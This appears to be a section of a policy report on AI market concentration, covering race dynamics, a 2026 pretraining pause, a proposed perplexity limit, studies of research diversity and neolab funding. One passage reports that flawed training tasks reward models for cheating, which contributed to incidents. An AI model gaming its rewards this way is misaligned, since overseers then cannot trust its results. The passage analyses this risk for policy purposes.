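Customers reward safety most when they would suffer the harm themselves, can judge the product and can switch to a competitor. A bank may well pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay for one that won't help a stranger design a virus. Competition gives customers alternatives, but it may also give developers more reason to hide risks. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the prospect of a winner-take-all market encourages companies to under-report risks, but it does not measure this effect.

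Liability covers harm to strangers, but only up to what the company owns. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and the developer had $100 billion, it would pay at most a tenth of the loss. A small firm reaches this limit sooner, so liability gives large firms more reason than small ones to guard against the worst accidents, unless the law requires insurance.

Recruits are another source of pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This "Race to the Top", as Amodei calls it, needs rival employers, so it can't happen in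 a monopoly. The evidence comes from an executive describing the success of the company's own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see from outside, which don't include unpublished architectures.

### The restraint of late 2026

The leading AI companies recently gave this theory a partial test. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where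 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. It is also well below the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The race model would predict roughly this difference. A leader acting alone can be only as cautious as its lead allows, while a law that slows every firm leaves their order unchanged. The six-week delay fits the same pattern because it uses up part of a lead of a few months. Investors did not initially punish Anthropic for the delay, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that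 day.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies make such decisions at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A general slowdown would benefit a leader, which gives rivals a reason to distrust the terms but doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text and argued that developers should use this measure for shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human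 ability, and that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would show competitors where OpenAI stands. In the race model, knowing competitors' positions can make a race more dangerous. But developers also need this information to end a race, because they can't keep to a common limit unless they can check one another's positions.

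By early December, one company had slowed down a little on its own, and two had exchanged data and proposals. It probably helped that there were so few companies, since three or four can negotiate more easily than thirty. Chinese developers are the obvious weakness in such an agreement. If they are 6 to 12 months behind, an agreement among the American leaders alone could last about that long before the leaders had to choose between breaking it and being overtaken.

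### How a shared limit steers research

Any limit must apply to a particular measure, and developers will put their effort into whatever that measure leaves out. Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and at one quarter its perplexity would be 4. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A limit set near today's level would therefore soon bind.

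Loss measures the result of pretraining, not what the model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which developers set it tasks and reward success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's proposal on Anthropic's behalf but listed this as one of its drawbacks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

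Kaplan's larger worry is that if pretraining were limited, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. A badly designed training task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic, which has thousands of these tasks, reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining adopted for safety would move research towards a less safe way of making models capable.

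Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe more ways around the limit. A company could train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, which would make its perplexity hard to interpret. It could also keep developing better pretraining methods and use them all at once if the limit were lifted. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because even an imperfect delay is useful and an outside auditor would probably notice the worst evasions. They would like it more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods, but that would close off part of the search for new designs, including any safer ones.

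The way a model splits text into tokens also affects the measure. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 300, but one divides the page into 500 tokens and the other into 750. Their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4, so the second appears much closer to the limit. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Measuring loss per page instead of per token would solve this particular problem.

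It would not solve the problem for architectures that don't predict text. A program that reasons with explicit logic, for example, has no perplexity. If the rules ignored such systems, companies would have a reason to invest in them, whether or not they were safer than transformers. Requiring every advanced system to report a perplexity would shut these designs out and entrench the transformer. A limit based on what the finished system can do would treat designs more evenly.

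Pachocki's milestone could steer research in a better direction by giving companies that want the limit raised a reason to work on making AI easier to understand. That reason is stronger if each company may proceed once it has met the standard itself. If one company's success allows all the others to proceed too, each will be tempted to let someone else pay for the research.

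## Publication records and researcher surveys

The economic models make predictions about research portfolios, which the leading AI companies mostly keep secret. Published papers are the best public substitute. They list dates and usually the authors' employers, so they can show whether and when the range of subjects shrank, and whether companies cover a smaller range than universities.

### How to measure topic diversity

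Half a million papers are too many for anyone to read, so many of these studies use a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. One group might contain "patients", "clinical" and "healthcare", and another "proofs", "theorems" and "automated reasoning". The program describes each paper as a mixture of these topics, and adding up the mixtures gives each topic's share of the field. The more often two topics appear in the same paper, the closer together they are considered to be.

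Three measures turn these shares and distances into a single number:

- Balance uses only the shares. One version is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, applied to topics instead of firms: four equal topics score 2,500, while one topic with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each score 5,200, which means less diversity.
- The Weitzman measure uses only the distances. It arranges the topics in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches, and adds up the distances. A field with 9,998 papers on neural networks, one on logic and one on evolutionary algorithms can score as high as a field split evenly among the three.
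- The Rao-Stirling index uses both. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Two equal topics at a distance of 0.2 score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and at a distance of 0.8 they score 0.2.

These measures can give different results for a neglected design. If all but a handful of researchers abandon it, balance gets worse, but the Weitzman measure barely changes because the topic still exists. Those few researchers may be enough to revive it later. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) point out in *A narrowing of AI research?* that many of the key ideas behind deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical only in the 2010s.

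### AI papers up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues applied all three measures to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They collected 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and identified the AI papers by category and vocabulary, including papers that applied AI in other sciences. Their topic model produced 750 topics, and they dropped 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

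Diversity, as measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, but stopped growing from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly before it levelled off. The authors repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic model and an equal number of papers from each year since 2010. The general pattern held, though some versions showed a decline at the end.

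AI research was much more diverse in 2020 than in 2012 by most of these measures, so "narrowing" is a strong word for this result. But much of the added variety came from new uses of deep learning. Topics in computer vision and language gained share, while symbolic methods (which manipulate explicit facts and rules) and statistical methods outside deep learning lost share. So a field can spread into many more applications while relying on fewer kinds of design.

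### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and repeated the sampling 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies wrote more about advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, and less about health, law and symbolic AI. Part of the gap therefore reflects what companies sell, and that part is weak evidence about which designs they test. Companies also wrote more than their share on one safety topic, adversarial examples, which are inputs made to fool a model.

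A second test in the same paper gives weaker results. It covers 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, over the years 2018 to 2020, and estimates how much less diverse a company's research is than that of another organisation with the same number of papers. Of the 18 estimates, 15 are negative, as expected, but only five are statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level. The paper's table puts at least one asterisk, its sign for statistical significance, beside all 18, including one with a t-value of −0.15. (A t-value is the estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, and it normally has to be beyond about 2 in either direction to count.)

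Three of those five come from versions with organisation fixed effects, which adjust separately for everything about each organisation that stays the same. That usually includes its type, since Google was a company in all three years and Stanford was a university. Suppose Google's diversity score is 2 points below average every year. Attributing the 2 points to being a company, to being Google, or to any mixture of the two fits the data equally well. Only organisations that changed type could separate the two effects, and hardly any did. These estimates therefore can't show the effect of being a company, although Klinger and colleagues treat them as the stronger evidence. Without them, two of nine estimates are clearly negative. The evidence that companies are narrower comes mostly from the random samples, in which a few very large companies have a lot of influence on the results.

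The fixed effects are more useful for comparing universities with one another. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, which are among the most prestigious, were also among the narrowest, covering fewer topics than their number of papers would suggest. The margins of error are wide, but if the finding is right, narrowness is not limited to firms with shareholders. Elite universities also work with companies more than other universities do. They may have followed the companies' lead, or both may have chosen the methods that were working.

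Meanwhile, the leading firms' share of papers was falling. The 15 most active companies took part in almost 60 percent of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when there were few such papers, about 25 percent between 2015 and 2019, and just under 20 percent in early 2020. Their share fell at the end of this period because everyone else was publishing more, while their own output did not fall. By this count, research was becoming less concentrated in the same years that its diversity stopped growing.

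Companies could still shape the field if other researchers copy them. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for year and topic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) also finds that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and favour recent work, which would make older, neglected designs easier to forget. But researchers also cite papers because the methods in them work, so citation counts don't measure a company's influence separately from the quality of its results.

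### Why another study finds a turn in 2012

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, cover a longer period. They sorted 494,311 papers published in AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality in topic size with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and close to 1 when one topic has all the papers. The example above, with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, has a coefficient of 0.45. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose.

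Zhou and colleagues describe this as consistent with Klinger's finding, but one study shows diversity rising quickly from 2012 to 2017, while the other shows that it had already begun to fall.

The choice of papers probably explains most of this difference. Of the AI papers in Klinger's data, 94 percent date from after 2012, so diversity may have risen partly because whole communities of researchers began posting their work on arXiv. The journals and conferences in Zhou's data had covered many of those communities for decades, along with older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems. In those journals and conferences, deep learning grew at the expense of established topics. Klinger and colleagues also counted papers that applied AI in other sciences, where a new use of deep learning could add a topic. Zhou and colleagues included only AI journals and conferences, which excluded most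 of these papers.

The measures also differ. The Gini coefficient ignores the distance between topics, while the Rao-Stirling index rises when researchers move into distant subjects. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Klinger's balance measure also ignores distance and still rose until 2017.

Cen and colleagues date the rise in the AI market's concentration to after late 2022. If inequality among topics began to rise in 2012, it did so about ten years earlier. The 2012 date doesn't rule out corporate influence, because Google and Microsoft were already rich by then, but it fits better with Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that deep learning grew until it overshadowed other topics.

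### The years of the language model

Language models have since become a large part of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19 percent of that year's 19,800 papers.

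The number of remaining papers nearly doubled over the same three years, from about 8,400 to 16,080, so research on language models grew without other research shrinking overall. Papers on diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. A new approach could evidently still spread very fast once it gave good results.

Paper counts for older subjects did less well. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), the five topics with the steepest declines between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024 all belonged to machine learning, including classical statistical inference and the theory of fairness. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, which covers more than 100,000 conference papers, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report flat or falling numbers for machine translation and graph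 neural networks. Safety and robustness grew the most steeply of all. Much of that growth probably comes from work on making language models safer, which is valuable but does little to test a different architecture.

The strongest recent evidence of falling diversity comes from Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They listed the technical terms in each paper rather than using a topic model, then drew 100,000 random pairs of papers for each year and measured the distance between the papers in each pair, from 0 for identical use of terms to 1 for no terms in common. Between 2015 and 2025, the average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics but fell at an almost constant rate in computer science. They attribute the fall to computer science research increasingly concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

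Some of the fall may have other causes. The study covers all of computer science, so it would show a decline if AI grew faster than other subjects such as databases. If AI papers went from 30 to 60 percent of the total, the chance that both papers in a random pair were about AI would rise from 9 to 36 percent, even if AI research stayed equally varied. Papers have also become more alike in form. In biomedicine, standard phrases about licences and authors' roles accounted for most of an apparent loss of diversity. The researchers removed those phrases but made no such correction for computer science, where the share of papers with the same seven sections in the same order rose from 1 to 19 percent.

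The decline was under way by 2015 and has slowed slightly since 2021. If the recent concentration of the AI market were its main cause, the decline should have sped up.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, conclude the opposite, that AI research is broadening. They studied 13,388 papers that were popular between May 2023 and April 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and papers. Topic diversity, measured by the entropy of the topic labels, stayed near 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics.

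This is weak evidence of broadening. A flat line shows no change, and the number of papers per month had more than tripled by its peak, which by itself tends to raise measured entropy. A language model wrote the topic labels without a fixed list, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. After Du and colleagues merged such duplicates, five topics covered 56 percent of the papers. The sample also depends on users' votes, and papers with unusual combinations of topics received about twice as many votes as conventional ones.

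### Working with companies, and moving to them

If companies draw universities towards their own interests, joint projects are one likely way they do it. Maganur and Kejriwal examined about 127,000 AI papers posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025 in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). They compared the share of papers with both university and company authors to the share expected if authors teamed up at random.

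Suppose that 80 percent of authors work at universities and 20 percent at companies, and that every paper has five authors. Random teams would include both kinds 67 percent of the time. If 20 percent of papers are mixed, the index is 0.20 / 0.67, or about 0.3. The actual index was between about 0.23 and 0.37 in nearly every month, or 0.33 to 0.47 when the researchers estimated the affiliations missing from their data.

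Maganur and Kejriwal see a deepening divide between the two sectors, but the index shows no overall trend, so collaboration is weak only compared with random teams. That is a demanding standard, since most people write papers with their own colleagues. In the same data, about three quarters of the 2025 papers with a known company author also had a university author, though most university papers involved no company.

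Hiring is a more direct way for companies to influence AI research. One respondent to a 2025 survey of AI researchers complained that students graduate and then do the opposite of what the world needs. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced the careers of 60,701 AI researchers through the affiliations on their papers and found that 4,751 (8 percent) had moved from universities to industry. Moves were most common from elite universities, and Google was often the main destination.

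Researchers who had published on deep learning were about 76 percent more likely to move to industry in a given year than those who had not. The difference shrank to 19 percent once Jurowetzki and colleagues controlled for citations, number of papers and professional contacts. Companies therefore hired many people who already worked on the dominant approach. Such hiring moves deep learning research from one employer to another without changing how much of it there is. It could even make a university department more varied. If a department has ten deep learning researchers and ten others, and a company hires four of the deep learning researchers, deep learning's share drops from 50 to 38 percent.

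Company hiring would narrow the field if researchers dropped unusual projects after leaving academia. Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked citations rather than topics, and found that movers' influence rose at first relative to that of similar researchers who stayed in academia, then declined as they spent longer in industry. A year later, Klinger and colleagues listed changes of topic after a move as a question for future research. Company papers as a whole suggest that movers work more on language, vision and recommendation systems, but many may have done so before they moved.

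University research also shifted without researchers changing jobs. Deep learning was at first more common in company papers than in university papers, but by 2020 universities seemed to have caught up. University researchers may have adopted it to follow the companies, to get hired by them, or because it worked best.

### What researchers say about the field's direction

The 2025 survey was part of a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67 percent from people based mainly in universities and 19 percent from corporate researchers. The panel of 24 experienced researchers behind the report gave the diversity of research approaches its own chapter.

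Among survey respondents who answered the question, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic topics are among those that lost share in Klinger's data, so many researchers apparently expected the field to need methods that it was studying less. Gizmodo covered the report under the headline *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. On reasoning, though, respondents mostly wanted to add to the current approach, and 76.9 percent rated the combination of learning and reasoning as very important.

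Only a little over half of the respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer these questions, and 79 percent of them said reasoning was relevant to their own work. People who study symbolic methods were probably more likely to take part. The survey also predates much of the recent progress in AI reasoning, so the answers might be different today.

The survey answers give mixed support to the idea that researchers want back the safety properties of older designs. About 72 percent of respondents rated explainability and verifiability as very important for reasoning systems. But only 37.4 percent thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and guaranteed results are the main safety advantage of symbolic methods. Researchers can also believe that the field needs other methods without believing that large companies have suppressed them.

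### Architectures and unpublished work

A paper's topic is a poor guide to the architecture it uses. Du and colleagues found that papers on diffusion models increasingly used transformers, the dominant architecture, in place of an older network called the U-Net. A count of topics would miss this kind of narrowing because the papers were still about diffusion models.

Keyword counts can just as easily make the opposite error. Maganur and Kejriwal illustrate their method with a 2025 paper on training state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Its abstract begins with the difficulty of training large language models, so a keyword count could easily classify it as a transformer paper. The database that Xue and colleagues built includes the architectures named in each paper, which would allow directly counting papers by architecture, but they analyzed growth and decline by topic.

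None of these studies isolates consolidation as a cause either. Most compare companies with universities, or one year with another. If a court split Google into ten companies, the comparison with universities might look the same, because all ten would still count as companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) adds that publication counts reveal little about how scientists' work and its unwritten rules have changed. Interviews could show, for example, whether researchers avoid a design because their employer discourages it or because they lack computing power, which Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson have shown is increasingly concentrated in industry.

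Corporate secrecy makes publication records and surveys harder to use as evidence. In 2020 Google opposed the publication of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, a co-author and a leader of Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in the dispute. The paper argued, among other things, that work on such models draws effort away from approaches that need fewer resources. It was still published, but other researchers may have concluded that such work was bad for their careers.

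Klinger and colleagues expected that the work companies kept private was mostly applied, and that including it would have made company research look even narrower. That assumption was reasonable for data that ended in 2020, but it is much less so now that the leading developers also keep their architectures secret.

Secrecy can make publication records overstate or understate the share of research on designs other than transformers. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 90 on transformers and 10 on other designs, so the true share is 10 percent. If it publishes half of the transformer work and all of the other work, because the other work has no commercial value, other designs make up 18 percent of its papers. If it withholds its work on other designs because one might give it an advantage, they make up none of its papers.

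## Who pays for unconventional AI research

Publication records miss research that companies keep secret, but those companies usually still announce the money they raise. Funding records can therefore help test whether consolidation narrows the search for safer architectures. If investors avoid alternatives to the dominant design, labs that pursue them should find it hard to raise money, and harder still as the leaders raise more.

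### The totals with and without the largest rounds

Venture investors, who buy shares in young private companies, put $698.3 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. AI companies received $495.5 billion of it, or 71 percent, according to the data firm CB Insights, cited in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together 46 percent of the AI money. In all of 2025, AI financings above $5 billion made up only about 30 percent, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). AI's share is higher in the United States, at 82.7 percent of $515.8 billion through September, according to the trade association NVCA (2026).

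Estimates of total venture funding in the third quarter range from $159 billion from the database Crunchbase (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026) to $170.9 billion from the accounting firm KPMG (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026) and $187.2 billion from CB Insights. Much of the gap comes from what each tracker counts. CB Insights includes $10 billion for OpenAI that seems to be missing from Crunchbase's third-quarter total, and it counts $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club as venture capital. CB Insights and Crunchbase are much closer on AI funding, at $103.3 billion and $102 billion respectively.

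AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic raised $268.5 billion in those nine months. Kommersant reports that AI funding grew 2.8-fold in a year, so the whole field, including those two, raised about $177 billion in the same months of 2025. The other companies therefore raised about 50 percent more than the whole field had a year earlier. Much of that money went to very large companies. In the first quarter, the five largest American deals went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI ($20 billion), the robotaxi company Waymo ($16 billion) and the data company Databricks ($7 billion). These deals made up 73 percent of the quarter's American total, and the remaining $72.2 billion was relatively stable (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

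American venture deals under $100 million have raised roughly steady sums since 2024, though their share of venture money has fallen sharply because larger deals grew. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) puts that share at 43.8 percent in 2024, 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, a pace of $103 billion a year. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest form of the starvation claim, in which each dollar for OpenAI is a dollar less for somebody else.

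Small deals don't necessarily pay for different designs. The *Venture Monitor* forecasts that a record 10,000-plus American companies will raise their first venture round in 2026, partly because founders can now build on an existing model instead of training their own. A start-up that uses Claude to draft insurance letters adds to the AI total but doesn't test a new architecture. More frontier developers may not mean more designs either. Riley (2026) reports in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* that seven of the sixteen companies that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter were frontier labs. Three of those seven, DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI, are Chinese developers of language models.

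Concentration among the investors themselves may matter more for variety. According to NVCA, funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1 percent of American venture fund money through September, though they were only 6 percent of the funds that closed. First-time funds raised about 4.5 percent. Nisha Dua, who runs a small venture firm, argues in the *Venture Monitor* that in any big change of technology, money goes to the same networks and the same type of founder. Dua has an interest in saying so, since small firms attract their own backers by presenting themselves as different. But if the argument is right, ten thousand start-ups may have to convince a fairly small group of investors with similar tastes.

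### The neolabs

The funding of neolabs is the strongest evidence that investors pay for alternatives. Most neolab founders are well-known researchers who left OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or a university. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites one count of 29 labs founded since June 2024, with $23 billion between them, and another of more than 40 labs with over $40 billion. Fewer than 35 percent of the labs in one of these counts sold anything.

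Even the larger figure is less than a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in nine months. It is still a very large sum for companies that mostly have no product, and they raised nearly all of it while the market was supposedly closing to newcomers. Crunchbase's data also suggest that newcomers could still raise money, since half of all venture funding in the third quarter went to companies founded since 2022, a group that excludes both OpenAI and Anthropic.

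The table separates money that labs have reportedly raised from money they are still discussing. Labs may not yet have received even the money listed as raised. The *Venture Monitor* notes that investors pay many of the largest rounds in stages or count earlier promises toward the announced total, including $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. A lab that announces $1 billion and receives it in equal yearly payments over four years has $250 million to spend in the first year.

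The figures for Emulate, Ineffable Intelligence and Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs come from Dina (2026), *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, which warns that Emulate's investors had not agreed terms. Thinking Machines was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, cites a later figure of $5 billion to $6 billion. Rojas's article reads as though the chipmaker Nvidia paid all $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised. That is surely a slip, because $8 billion is the total of the lab's rounds from all investors ($1 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 and $5 billion in 2026). The entry for Discovery Loop is based on a Financial Times report summarised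 on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

| Lab and founder | Money raised | Under discussion | Departure from current language models | Stated safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | About $8bn, 2024–26 | None reported | Undisclosed | A safe superintelligence is its only goal and product |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | $2bn, 2025 | $1bn to $6bn | Small: a service for adapting models, and a model of its own | Preventing misuse and sharing alignment research |
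| Reflection (Misha Laskin) | $2bn, 2025 | None included | Small: language models with open weights | None specific to the design |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | About $1.2bn, 2024–26 | None reported | Learns the structure of space and generates 3D scenes | None reported |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | $1.2bn, 2026 | None reported | Undisclosed; intended to speed up science | None reported |
| Flapping Airplanes (Asher Spector and others) | About $1.2bn, 2026 | None reported | Aims to train models on far less data | None reported |
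| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1bn, 2026 | None reported | Learns by trial and error from its own experience, not from human text | None reported |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | $1.03bn, 2026 | None reported | Predicts the gist of what will happen next, not exact words or pixels | Systems that are controllable and safe |
| Aether AI (Biwei Huang) | $20m, 2026 | None reported | Models cause and effect, at first for robots | More reliable behaviour |
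| Emulate (Jack Parker-Holder and others) | None reported | Up to $700m | Simulates worlds that a user or robot can act in | None reported |

### How different the designs are

The labs in the table have raised about $18 billion. Safe Superintelligence raised nearly half of that, but it has published no research since it started, so outsiders can't tell whether it is funding a new architecture or a transformer. Thinking Machines and Reflection work close to the mainstream. Flapping Airplanes may produce a new design, but its stated purpose is efficiency, through better training from less data and chips that spend less time idle.

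The labs that depart most clearly from conventional AI research are World Labs, Ineffable, AMI Labs and Aether. Together they have about $3.4 billion, roughly 1.5 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first nine months of 2026. Whether this leaves them severely underfunded depends on what they need. A billion dollars buys many experiments and a few fairly large training runs, but far less computing power than the leading labs buy.

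Three of these four labs, and Emulate, build what their founders call world models, which are systems trained to predict how a physical environment behaves. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. The label identifies a purpose more than an architecture, because it covers different kinds of system. Li divides the field into renderers, which produce convincing pictures; simulators, which reproduce physical structure faithfully enough to train robots; and planners, which work out what a robot should do. Li also complains that a video model showing impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly are both called world models.

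The network inside may well be conventional. LeCun's earlier systems of this kind at Meta still used transformers to process video, but changed what the network learned to predict. An ordinary model trained on video of a glass falling off a table might learn to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the random glitter of the fragments. LeCun's method summarises each frame as a list of numbers and trains the network to predict the next summary, so the network can learn that the glass will break without predicting the position of each shard.

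Some money does reach labs that change the network itself. Liquid AI, which grew out of MIT research on a different kind of neural network, raised $250 million in December 2024 in a round led by the chipmaker AMD. Other labs change how a model writes. A diffusion language model starts with blanks or random tokens and improves the whole passage over several steps, while a standard model adds one token at a time. In Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, partners at the venture firm discuss why the large labs are unlikely to pursue this method when their current plans are already so productive. Their explanation closely resembles Lensman's account of why experienced firms stay with an old technology. However, Google showed an experimental diffusion language model in May 2025, so large labs may try a method without committing much to it.

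The distinction between architecture and application also matters when interpreting investors' enthusiasm. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures told O'Brien that there will be many types of model with many architectures, and the firm's investments include a video-game world model, a weather-prediction company and a maker of specialised chips. Companies like these can succeed without displacing language models because they serve other customers. These investments are good evidence that investors will pay for variety in specialised markets, but much weaker evidence that anyone will pay for a safer general-purpose assistant to compete with Claude or ChatGPT.

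### How many offer a safety property

Four of the ten labs state some safety aim, but none has tied it to a published test. Thinking Machines promises good practices that any developer could adopt. Safe Superintelligence has made safety its whole purpose, but the phrase "one goal and one product" in its founding announcement doesn't specify a property that an outsider could check.

Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* quotes the announcement and adds that investors were responding to the lab's team and goals, since the lab had not yet demonstrated anything.

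Aether and AMI Labs come closer to making claims that engineers could test. Aether argues that a system which has only learned patterns may rely on a shortcut that fails in a new setting (Dina, 2026, *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*). For example, a robot might learn that wet floors are shiny and then fail to recognise a wet floor that is matt. If Aether's system learned why a floor is slippery, it should behave more predictably in places it has never seen. Engineers could test this by comparing it with an ordinary robot model of similar ability. LeCun has long proposed systems that keep their actions within bounds by searching for those whose predicted results satisfy built-in limits. This approach depends heavily on accurate predictions, because a planner that wrongly predicts that an action is harmless will go ahead with it.

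Other unconventional designs could make safety harder. Ineffable relies on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears may be riskier than pretraining. A system that learned without human text might also not reason in words that people can read. So funding for unconventional designs should be counted separately from funding for safer ones, which is much smaller. Aether, which makes the most specific claim in the table, has raised about one fiftieth as much as AMI Labs.

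### Investors who are also suppliers and rivals

Nvidia has backed Safe Superintelligence, Reflection, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes, and would provide about half of the new money for Thinking Machines if that deal goes ahead. It also sells the chips most of these labs depend on. If Nvidia put $3 billion into a lab's $6 billion funding round and the lab spent half of the $6 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would get its $3 billion back as revenue and keep its shares in the lab.

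This arrangement gives Nvidia a reason to support variety, because it earns money from any design that needs many chips. It has less reason to support a design that runs well on a few ordinary processors, as some programs based on explicit logic do. Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception because it wants to get more out of every chip, though cheaper training could also bring Nvidia more customers.

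Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in the AI lab Flapping Airplanes through its venture arm, GV. Such investments let a large company pay for research that its own managers would not approve, and may also give it an early view of a competitor. The lab gets funding in either case. But if the same few companies supply money and chips to forty neolabs, those labs are less independent than they look, and a change of plans at one of those companies could affect many labs at once.

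Radical Ventures, the source of much of the publicity about neolabs, led the $1.2 billion funding round for Discovery Loop. The firm's figures may be accurate, but its view that small labs can compete with the largest ones also promotes its own investment.

### Public and charitable money

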